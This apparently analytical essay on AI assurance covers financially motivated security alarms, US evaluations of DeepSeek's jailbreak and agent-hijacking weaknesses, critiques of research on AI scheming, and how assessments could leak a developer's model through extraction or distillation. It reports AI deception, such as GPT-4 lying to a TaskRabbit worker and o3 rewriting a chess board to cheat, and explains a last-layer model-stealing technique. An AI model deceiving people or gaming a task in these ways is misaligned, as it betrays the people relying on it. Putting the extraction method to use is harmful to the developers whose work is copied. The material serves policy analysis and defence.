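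A financial motive is a reason to check a report, but it does not show that the report is false. Security research costs money, and someone who finds a real flaw can profit from it in most of the same ways as someone who invents one. In the two best-known cases of security research tied to share trading, the flaws were real.

### St. Jude Medical, 2016

On 25 August 2016, the short seller Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec published a report alleging that hackers could attack St. Jude's implanted heart devices. Muddy Waters predicted that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years, according to Fierce Biotech, and argued that regulators should recall the devices. MedSec had brought its findings to Muddy Waters three months earlier and also held a short position, Cardiovascular Business reported. St. Jude's shares fell as much as 10% that day and closed about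 5% down.

St. Jude called the report false and misleading the next day (Newmarker, 2016, *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*). Muddy Waters responded the following Monday with a video of an apparent attack on a pacemaker. It also published a review by a former CIA analyst, who found signs of "deception" throughout St. Jude's statement (Muddy Waters, *St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*), but the wording of a press release is not evidence of whether a pacemaker can be hacked. University of Michigan researchers then concluded that the report was flawed and did not prove the vulnerabilities (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). At this stage, a sensible reader might have suspected that the vulnerabilities were invented.

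In Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes better evidence, from his team's attempt to reproduce the main finding. The team watched MedSec use a modified home monitor to make an implantable defibrillator deliver shocks, and measured the shocks at the device's leads. The team then modified a second monitor and sent commands from several feet away. This took less than three hours with a laptop and cheap tools, and such monitors sold on eBay for under $30. The team found that the attack worked because the implants accepted a fixed three-byte code in place of a properly calculated one. Anyone who extracted the software from a hospital programming device could read that code.

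Muddy Waters' lawyers had retained the team, so it was not disinterested either. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the government's cyber emergency team for industrial systems also confirmed vulnerabilities that MedSec had identified, according to RAPS. Green writes that the FDA later recalled many of the devices. The most frightening scenario, an attack on thousands of patients at once, remained hypothetical because MedSec had not claimed to know how to take over the home monitors remotely.

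The central alarm was therefore true, and St. Jude was wrong to dismiss it. The Michigan researchers may still have been right that the original report did not prove it. Testing a defibrillator could not settle whether the forecast of lost revenue was correct.

### AMD, 2018

In March 2018, CTS Labs, a small Israeli security company, announced what it called 13 critical vulnerabilities in the chip maker AMD's products. It had given AMD less than 24 hours' notice (AMD, 2018). According to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018), the public paper contained no technical detail, and CTS Labs warned that it might have an economic interest in the shares of the firms it wrote about.

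PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question* reported that Viceroy Research, a short seller, promptly declared that AMD was worth "$0.00" and would have to file for bankruptcy. Viceroy openly admitted it was shorting the stock. Viceroy and CTS Labs denied any financial relationship, and CTS Labs denied sending Viceroy its research, but its co-founder confirmed that sharing research with stock analysts was part of the business (TechPowerUp's *Viceroy Research and CTS-Labs Make Their Positions Known on "AMD Flaws"* (2018)). SearchSecurity reported that someone had leaked the research to Viceroy before publication.

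CTS Labs had given its full findings to the security firm Trail of Bits and said the firm had validated them. AMD planned fixes and published its own assessment about a week after the announcement. The flaws were real, but independent researchers told Axios that essentially all of the attacks required a computer that had already been hacked, so they could make a break-in worse but not cause one.

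The AMD flaws were real but exaggerated, most of all by Viceroy. It is unclear whether CTS Labs meant to mislead anyone. Tom's Hardware found that CTS Labs staff got some technical points wrong in an interview, and left open whether the problems came from inexperience or malice. These two cases became famous because of the money involved, so they are weak evidence of how often short sellers' alarms are true.

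### A disputed flaw in an AI browser

The closest AI parallel is a dispute over Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can carry out tasks for its user. In November 2025 the security firm SquareX reported that a hidden interface in Comet let built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer without permission. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that this was "fake security research" (*SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*), though it also blocked the attack as a precaution.

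SquareX had demonstrated the attack by installing a malicious extension that impersonated one of Comet's own. Perplexity objected that a user would have to load the malware by hand. SquareX replied that the demonstration was meant to show how much power the interface had, and that other routes, such as a compromised supplier, would need less help from the user. SquareX disclosed how it had set up the demonstration, so it did not stage a deceptive alarm. The companies disagree mostly about how likely the conditions for an attack are to be met.

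SquareX also had a commercial interest in reporting the flaw. Its *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* advertises the company's product beside the finding. But Perplexity had as clear an interest in denying the flaw. The public evidence fits either an exaggerated flaw or a true alarm, and does not show that SquareX made anything up.

### The US evaluations of DeepSeek

Political motives are harder to assess when the alarm comes from an official assessor. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference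 models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation a political "hit piece". He makes uncensored models himself, so he has a stake in how people view weak safeguards. He accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak but attributed this to lower spending on safety training. He mainly accused CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's Chinese servers and running its models at home, comparing them with the wrong models, and relying on private tests that nobody else could repeat.

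The first charge is weak as a criticism of the tests. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models instead of using DeepSeek's own service. NIST did not allege spying or hidden backdoors in its announcement.

Hartford makes a better point when he complains that CAISI left out other open models, which anyone can download. The comparison did include one American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but one model is not enough to tell whether weak safeguards are a problem of Chinese models or of open models generally. Testing Meta's Llama or models from the French developer Mistral would have helped.

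Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, but others have found similar weaknesses. Enkrypt AI, which has a commercial interest in AI security, published *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025). The China Media Project, a research group, also found several Chinese models vulnerable to jailbreaking, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*.

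CAISI's finding that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives is harder to interpret. Hartford objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. A year later, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese and other models and got more complicated results. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed areas of documented abuse. CAISI's figure concerned older models from another company, so this doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to apply the figure to Chinese models in general.

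CAISI's later work is some evidence against a uniform bias. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by NIST in May 2026, reports that CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. CAISI found the DeepSeek model cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST reported that CAISI later judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

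The same evaluation put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier, but this estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on three other tests, covering hacking, abstract reasoning and software work. CAISI keeps the software test private, which stops developers from training on the answers but also stops outsiders from checking the result. An assessor that fixes its tests in advance can't pick them by result, but it could still choose tests on which it expects a gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed to an independent index in which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

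Lutnick's statement is the clearest exaggeration, because tests of three models from one company cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. Nothing in this dispute suggests that CAISI invented its results.

### Honest overreading in research on scheming

Sincere researchers can also raise an alarm that is stronger than their evidence supports. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, examined studies of whether AI models "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compared these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting its signs.

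In a popular anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a visual puzzle for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so nobody else can tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

They also criticise missing controls. In one study, models told to give wrong answers did so more often than models told to give right ones. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could simply show that models follow instructions. A useful control keeps an experiment's structure but removes its menacing story. For example, if a model responds inconsistently to conflicting orders to finish its task and to shut down, researchers could test whether it is as inconsistent with two conflicting orders about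 a harmless subject such as dessert.

Some findings survive this scrutiny. In a study of chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempted hacks, though these might just have been bad moves. But OpenAI's o3 had tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accepted the claim that it often cheated. They did not dismiss the danger of scheming, but argued that the studies could not support strong claims in either direction. Their argument covers only work published by mid-2025.

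None of this is fabrication. Many of the researchers published their code and warned that their results were preliminary, but others often left out the warnings when citing the work. An assessor can make this less likely by stating how often a behaviour occurred, and what instructions led to it, in the same sentence as the alarming example.

### When a fabricated alarm pays

Suppose a fraudster holds a $10 million short position in an AI developer and publishes a fabricated alarm. If investors believe it, the shares fall by 5% and the fraudster makes $500,000. If there is a 30% chance that investors believe it, the expected gain is $150,000. If there is also a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the fraud earns $50,000 on average. These numbers are invented, though 5% is close to St. Jude's fall on the first day.

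Now suppose an assessor must reproduce the danger before anyone publishes the alarm. The chance that people believe a fabricated alarm drops to 5% rather than zero, because a few fabrications still get through. The table also includes an honest short seller who has found a real flaw, and whose chance of being believed is assumed to rise to 80% once the assessor reproduces the danger.

| Alarm | Chance of belief | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Average result |
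|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, no check | 30% | $150,000 | $100,000 | +$50,000 |
| Fabricated, reproduction required | 5% | $25,000 | $100,000 | −$75,000 |
| Real flaw, no check | 30% | $150,000 | — | +$150,000 |
| Real flaw, reproduction required | 80% | $400,000 | — | +$400,000 |

The fraud stops being profitable when the chance that people believe the alarm falls below 20%. Reproducing findings also makes honest research more profitable, which a ban on trading would not do. But a fixed fine won't deter fraud if the trading position is large enough. With a $50 million position, even a 5% chance of being believed yields an expected $125,000, which makes the fraud profitable again. The fine should therefore rise with the size of the position.

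Reproducing a reported flaw works less well against exaggeration than against fabrication. If someone bases a wild prediction on a small but real flaw, a test can confirm the flaw without checking the prediction. For example, running CTS Labs' code could not have disproved Viceroy's claim that AMD was worthless. An assessor should therefore state which parts of an alarm it reproduced and which it did not examine.

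### Penalties and honest reporters

The argument for penalties is that a false alarm can burden its target far more than its author, so without a penalty, raising one may be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. The objection is that honest people make mistakes and may keep quiet if a mistake could ruin them. Which concern should take priority depends largely on what an accuser must prove to have the alarm's author penalized.

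Under a knowing-falsity standard, only people who knew their report was false or staged the evidence pay the fine, while under a negligence standard, careless people pay it too. Negligence is easier to prove, and fining it gives people a reason to check their work. But suppose an unpaid researcher has a 10% chance of being wrong and a tribunal would call one in five wrong reports careless. With a $1 million fine, publishing a warning that is probably true would have an expected cost of $20,000 for the researcher. If the tribunal instead had to find deliberate falsehood, and wrongly did so for one in a hundred mistaken reports, the expected cost would be $1,000.

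Carelessness is also hard to define in a young field. Summerfield and colleagues found weak controls in widely cited research, and a negligence standard might punish the people who did that research along with frauds. The threat of litigation can also silence people who are right. St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation, and Green writes that he delayed describing his team's work partly because of the dispute, although his team had reproduced the central flaw.

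The knowing-falsity standard lets more frauds go unpunished. If it halved the chance of a fine in the example, the expected penalty would fall to $50,000, and an unchecked fraud would earn $100,000 on average. If reproduction were required, the same fraud would still lose $25,000 on average. Good checking therefore makes it possible to use the knowing-falsity standard, which is safer for honest reporters.

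On balance, people should be fined only if they knew their alarm was false, and those who made an honest error should only have to correct it. People who trade on their own alarms should arguably be held to a stricter standard, because they expect to profit, can usually afford an independent check, and choose when to publish.

### Reproduction, logs and the right of reply

Requiring reproduction is also risky, because a true alarm may be hard to reproduce. A rare harmful answer might take hundreds of attempts to reproduce, and the developer controls access to the model and can change the product in the meantime. According to Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control*, SquareX said that its attack on Comet, which other researchers had also carried out, stopped working after Perplexity quietly changed the browser. Anyone who first tried the attack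 after that change might have concluded that SquareX had fabricated it.

Preserved logs can help settle such disputes. A useful record includes the full prompts and outputs, the system version, the settings, the time, and both failed and successful attempts. The hidden instruction in a staged demonstration would then either appear in the log or leave a gap that the submitter has to explain. A submitter can forge a log, especially with a language model's help, so the assessor should compare it with the developer's own records. The developer might alter those too, which is a reason for both sides to deposit copies with the assessor as soon as someone raises an alarm.

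The accused also needs time to reply. AMD was given one day, which was too short for a serious answer. Perplexity said that it could not open SquareX's report and that SquareX ignored its requests for access, while SquareX said it had received no response. An assessor that handled the exchange could record what each side received and when. It should publish the developer's reply beside its own findings, but the developer should not be able to block publication, as St. Jude presumably would have done. If the alleged danger is urgent, the assessor can warn the developer and the relevant authority at once, mark the claim as unconfirmed, and give the developer a fixed deadline before going public.

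## Using an assessment to obtain a competitor's work

To refute an alarm, a developer usually has to show the assessor its logs, its internal test results or the model itself, and a rival would pay for much of that material. Extraction means using an assessment to obtain it, and can happen even when the report is true and the assessor's verdict is correct. There seems to be no public record of a case in AI assurance. But AI companies have accused rivals of copying their models on a huge scale through customer accounts. In two older disputes, over pesticides and over Chinese business licences, companies complained that official reviews had given competitors the benefit of their work.

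### Five routes to a rival's work

A rival could pose as an assessor or hire one. For example, a developer could secretly fund a new testing firm that offers a competitor a free review of its next model and reports what it learns to the developer. Developers choose their assessors, and the field is small, so an unknown firm would struggle to get deep access. It would have a better chance of getting an ordinary account through a research programme that accepts applications from strangers.

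An assessor's staff could also carry knowledge to another developer. An engineer who has spent six weeks reviewing one company's training methods will still know which ones worked when she starts at the next company. It is extraction if the second developer hires her to learn those methods, but not if she gives better advice because of what she has seen. An outsider would find it very hard to tell which had happened.

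Someone with an evaluation account could use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Computer scientists often call any copying of a model through its answers "model extraction", but here it counts as extraction only if the copier got access through an assessment.

A rival could also file a complaint to force a disclosure. For example, it might allege that a competitor's safety filter is easy to defeat, when the competitor can rebut this only by explaining how the filter works. If the assessor forwards the full explanation, the rival gets the design, even if its complaint was sincere. An assessor can prevent this by keeping the explanation confidential and telling the complainant only whether it was satisfactory, but then the complainant can't point out mistakes in it.

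Finally, a regulator or assessor could use data that one developer paid for to judge another developer's system. The second developer would save the cost of producing the data, even if it never saw them. Whether that is unfair depends largely on what the first developer was told when it submitted the data.

### RUSI's map of the risks

The most detailed study of the risks of outside access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops held between October and December 2025 and the views of 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers. It sorts the risks into seven categories: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, bypass of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues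 after it should have ended.

Model theft means getting a working copy of the model, either by taking its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one. The study's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but is not the main means, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are the ratings that matter most for a competitor, along with two for tampering and misuse:

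| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Bypass of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | — | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | — | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | — | High | High |
| Training data | — | High | Medium | Low |

A competitor would gain most from seeing the model's internals or training data, which assessors seldom see in full. Assessors usually get query access, which is rated high-risk only for bypassing safeguards, and that endangers the public more than the developer's trade secrets. A developer that refuses even query access to protect its intellectual property therefore has a fairly weak case.

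Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that "some of the threats are hypothetical". Not all of their examples come from assessments. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This shows that a whole model can leak through research access, but the recipients were not auditing Meta, and the leak gave the weights to everyone, not to one rival. Another example involves an insider, a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing designs for AI data centres.

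Google supported the project financially or otherwise, and it has an interest in how much access developers must grant. The paper states that it does not necessarily represent Google's views. RUSI's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, which a secretive developer would be unlikely to pay for. The list of dangers is probably more reliable than the ratings, because nobody has yet compared the ratings with actual incidents.

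### What a model's answers reveal about its design

Query access can sometimes reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's commercial models using only the customer interface.

The last layer of a language model takes an internal list of *h* numbers and turns it into a score for each of the *l* words or word fragments in the vocabulary. In symbols,

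scores = **W** × hidden state

where **W** is a table of *l* × *h* weights. Since *h* is much smaller than *l*, the scores can't vary freely. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* patterns. An attacker who sends more than *h* different prompts and compares the resulting lists can count the patterns, and the count is the model's width. When the team tried this on Pythia, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising after 2,048 prompts. Further algebra on the same lists gives **W** itself, except for an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

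Commercial interfaces did not show all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely words, but it let customers raise the scores of words they chose. The team pushed four words at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference word, and worked out their original scores from the differences between their log-probabilities and the reference word's. They repeated this across the vocabulary to obtain all the scores.

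| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the work and confirmed the widths. The team did not try to recover the last layer of the two larger models and deleted the data it had collected.

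These prices are for one layer, which is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the last layer holds about 131 million weights (a width of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000), or 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it holds 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer. Eight months later, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still listed only isolated components that researchers had taken from large language models, such as the last layer or the method for choosing the next word.

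Ordinary customers can mostly no longer use this attack, because OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. But an assessor with grey-box access may still get log-probabilities, so an assessment could make the attack possible again. The developer can reduce the risk by giving log-probabilities for only the most likely words and withholding the setting that raises the probability of chosen words. All the team's attacks on commercial interfaces needed that setting, and most assessors could do without it.

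### The distillation allegations

A competitor doesn't need a model's weights if it can train its own model to give similar answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had abused OpenAI's customer interface, not that it had broken in.

Anthropic made more specific accusations a year later. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described larger campaigns in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the new figures, shown here with those from February:

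| Anthropic's report | Accused company | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million |
| | Moonshot AI, May to July | over 23 million |
| | DeepSeek, 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| | Zhipu, June to July | over 3.4 million |

Operators linked to Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then used the reasoning to train its Qwen models, according to Anthropic.

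None of these allegations describes an assessment. The nearest link is in Anthropic's February post, which said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes. Anthropic did not say how many accounts were obtained that way or whether the applicants had claimed to be testing safety. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their own warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The routes it describes include customer interfaces, cloud providers, shared subscriptions and resellers known as "transfer stations".

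The agencies' support makes the allegations more credible, but the agencies were careless with dates. They say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used it for later updates, but an error like this in an official accusation is a reason to want to see the underlying evidence. Anthropic traced accounts through internet addresses and request records that outsiders can't examine, and it used the findings to argue for export controls that it already supported. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models. Even if the counts are all correct, they don't measure how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

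An evaluation account would still be useful to a copier. To find occasional faults, an assessor might run 250 prompts 600 times each. That would produce 150,000 answers, as many as Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. Repeated prompts make poor training data, and Alibaba's alleged campaign was a thousand times larger. But the assessor may also see the model's full reasoning, which the copiers made an effort to obtain, and may see it before the model is on sale.

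Defences against distillation can also damage honest assessments. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as massive volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and a focus on valuable abilities. A thorough test of whether a model can hack computers would look much the same. The agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. If a developer did this to an independent researcher by mistake, the altered answers could hide a dangerous ability, and the researcher might publish a false clearance. Developers should therefore register evaluation accounts and exempt them from altered answers, or block suspicious accounts openly.

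### Pesticide data and paying for reuse

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered who may benefit from safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Under a law amended in 1978, the EPA could consider those data when another company applied to register a similar product, so the later applicant did not have to see or repeat the studies.

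Congress wanted to avoid costly duplicate research and bring competing products to market sooner, but it also gave some protection to the company that first submitted the data. For a new active ingredient, that company had exclusive use of its data for ten years. For 15 years after data was submitted, other companies could rely on it only if they offered to pay. If the companies couldn't agree on a price, an arbitrator set one. A later applicant that refused to take part could lose its registration, and a first company that refused lost its claim to payment.

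Monsanto argued that the government had taken its property. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, but held that the outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using data from that period for a competitor could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted before the 1972 guarantee. It also had none for data submitted after the 1978 amendments, because it knew the terms and submitted the data anyway to get a registration.

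An AI assessor could apply the same principle by telling developers, before they submit anything, whether it may reuse their data, for how long and at what price. Suppose a developer pays $2 million for a study of how much a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory, and two later developers rely on it. If the three split the cost equally, each would pay about $667,000.

The comparison has limits, because two pesticides with the same active ingredient are much more alike than two AI models trained by different companies. A study of one model's answers is weak evidence about another's. Reuse makes more sense for work that applies to both models, such as a laboratory protocol or a measurement of how well people do without AI. The analogy is closer when two products are built on the same model.

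### Technology disclosed in licensing reviews

The EPA scheme let competitors benefit from data without necessarily seeing them. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative accused China of a more direct method, using licences and other approvals to press foreign companies into giving up technology. According to the findings of its "Section 301" investigation into technology transfer, some reviews required more technical detail than necessary, and the expert panels that read the applications could include people with ties to Chinese competitors. Companies that wanted to sell in China had little choice but to comply.

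China denied this. In a September 2018 white paper, its State Council Information Office said that the government had not forced foreign companies to transfer technology and that they had done so through voluntary, paid contracts. China and the United States were then in a trade war, and both had reasons to present the facts in their own favour. Much of the American evidence came from companies that stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, so outsiders could not check individual cases. Even a voluntary contract can involve pressure, if a company signs it because it expects to be refused a licence otherwise.

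China's later rules are more useful to an assessor than the dispute about motives. Its Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, forbids officials to force technology transfer by administrative means. In a trade agreement signed the same month, China committed to request only the information a review needs and to keep outside experts who compete with the applicant from seeing it. These commitments don't prove the earlier accusations, and written rules don't show how officials behave. But the agreement's two restrictions would suit AI assurance, where the people best qualified to judge a frontier model often work, or recently worked, for another company that builds one.

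### Supervised work and limits on serving two developers

The simplest defence is to have assessors work on the developer's premises and devices. The developer first agrees with the assessor on the questions to answer and works out which records and tools those questions require. It then opens accounts that expire automatically and blocks copying to outside machines. Staff can show especially sensitive papers in a reading room, with an escort if necessary. The system logs what each person opens, and before the assessors leave, both sides check that the assessors' notes contain only agreed material. Charnock and colleagues found most of these measures in routine use in other industries.

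None of these safeguards can stop people from remembering what they read. The developer can also see from the logs which records an assessor finds suspicious, which could help it prepare a defence or hide a problem. A developer that controls the devices could withhold records, so the assessor should be able to report any request the developer refuses.

Limits on working for two developers deal more directly with what assessors remember. The strictest limit would bar an assessor from working for any of a client's competitors, but the field has only a few dozen organisations. If five developers each wanted three exclusive assessors, they would tie up 15 of them, and no assessor could compare one company's practices with another's. METR is due to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes its reviews more useful.

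A better rule applies to individual staff. An assessor could assign separate teams to competing developers, keep their files apart and make staff wait, say, six months before moving from one team to another. The wait costs money and helps only with knowledge that goes out of date quickly. Small organisations may also not have enough specialists for two teams.

Developers should compare this risk with the risk they already accept from their own employees. Suppose 500 employees have sensitive access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking secrets in a given year. That averages one leak every two years. Six embedded evaluators, each ten times as likely to leak, would add about 12% to the risk. These numbers are invented, and evaluators with contacts at rival companies might be even riskier, but a few well-supervised outsiders are unlikely to be a developer's main source of leaks.

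### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can run a test without showing the model to the assessor or the test questions to the developer. The developer wants to keep control of the weights, and the assessor doesn't want the developer to train on the questions.

The two sides first agree on a program that will load the model, give it the test questions, score its answers and release only the scores. A special processor loads the program into a secure enclave, a protected area that is supposed to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program, using a key from the chip maker. Each side checks the signature, then sends its encrypted material and a key that only that program can use. After the test, the program releases the scores and erases everything else.

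The extra computing time for confidential computing can be small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran language models of up to 70 billion parameters on graphics processors with and without it. The protected version was less than 7% slower for most typical queries, and the difference almost disappeared for larger models and longer texts. Frontier models run on many processors at once, so the result may not carry over fully. Organising the test is often harder than running it. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

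The protection depends on the chip maker and on who has physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers including a team at Georgia Tech read secret keys from Intel and AMD processors by tapping the connection to the memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Whoever owns the machine could try this, a developer to get the test items or an assessor to get the model. It would be safer to keep the machine in a data centre that neither controls.

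Secure hardware doesn't protect whatever the program releases. Anyone who receives detailed answers could use them for distillation, and a dishonest developer could build a model that hides test questions in its answers. Releasing only scores prevents most of this, but then the assessor can't read a strange answer and follow it up. The method suits a fixed examination much better than an open-ended search for dangers.

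### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of model weights without disclosing them. The assessor sends a question, and the developer returns the model's answer with a proof. The assessor can verify from the proof that a model with those weights produced the answer. Unlike an enclave, this method doesn't require trusting a chip maker.

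Generating the proofs takes far more computing than generating the answers. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving one run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in just under 25 seconds. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer methods may be faster, but frontier models are much larger than either of these.

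| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure graphics processors (Zhu, Yin and colleagues) | 70 billion parameters | Usually less than 7% extra time | Released answers; secrets, if someone tampers with the machine |
| *zkGPT* | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds per proof | Test questions and answers |
| *zkLLM* | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per proof | Test questions and answers |

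At 15 minutes each, proofs for 150,000 answers would take more than four years on one machine. Instead, the developer can commit to every answer, and the assessor can then pick 300 at random and ask for proofs of those, which would take about three days. If the developer had falsified 1% of the answers, the assessor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Proofs can also cover how a developer trained a model. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. An auditor could use them to check, for example, whether the training data contained certain copyrighted works. The method keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic normally withholds even from its embedded evaluators.

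In all these schemes the developer runs the model, so it sees the test questions and could train on them later. The proof also can't show that the committed model is the one customers use. A proof protects a developer against theft of its weights, but anyone who receives the model's answers can still try to copy the model by training on them (distillation).

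## Disputes over who owns and may publish the findings

Secrecy rules that protect a developer from its rivals can also keep an assessor's warning from the public. AI developers and assessors have openly disagreed about who may publish what, but there seems to be no public case in which a developer used a contract to suppress a warning of serious danger. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because successful suppression would leave little trace.

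### Four separate rights

Suppose an assessor asks an unreleased model 200 private questions about viruses and concludes that the model could help a novice make one. The assessment involves at least four rights, which can belong to different parties.

| Right | What it covers in the example | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| To the model and its secrets | The weights, training methods and safeguards | The developer |
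| To the test items | The 200 questions and their answers | The assessor, or whoever paid for them |
| To the results | The model's answers and its score | Whichever party the contract names |
| To publish the conclusions | The statement that the model could help a novice | The assessor, often only with the developer's approval |

A developer doesn't automatically own the score an assessor gives its model. Even if the assessor owns the score, it may have promised not to publish it.

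Each side also needs something the other wants to keep private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem". Secure hardware can ease that problem, but it doesn't determine who may publish the conclusion.

### When a secret is also evidence of danger

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out. The European Union's directive on trade secrets uses a similar test, and under both definitions information can qualify whether or not the public needs it.

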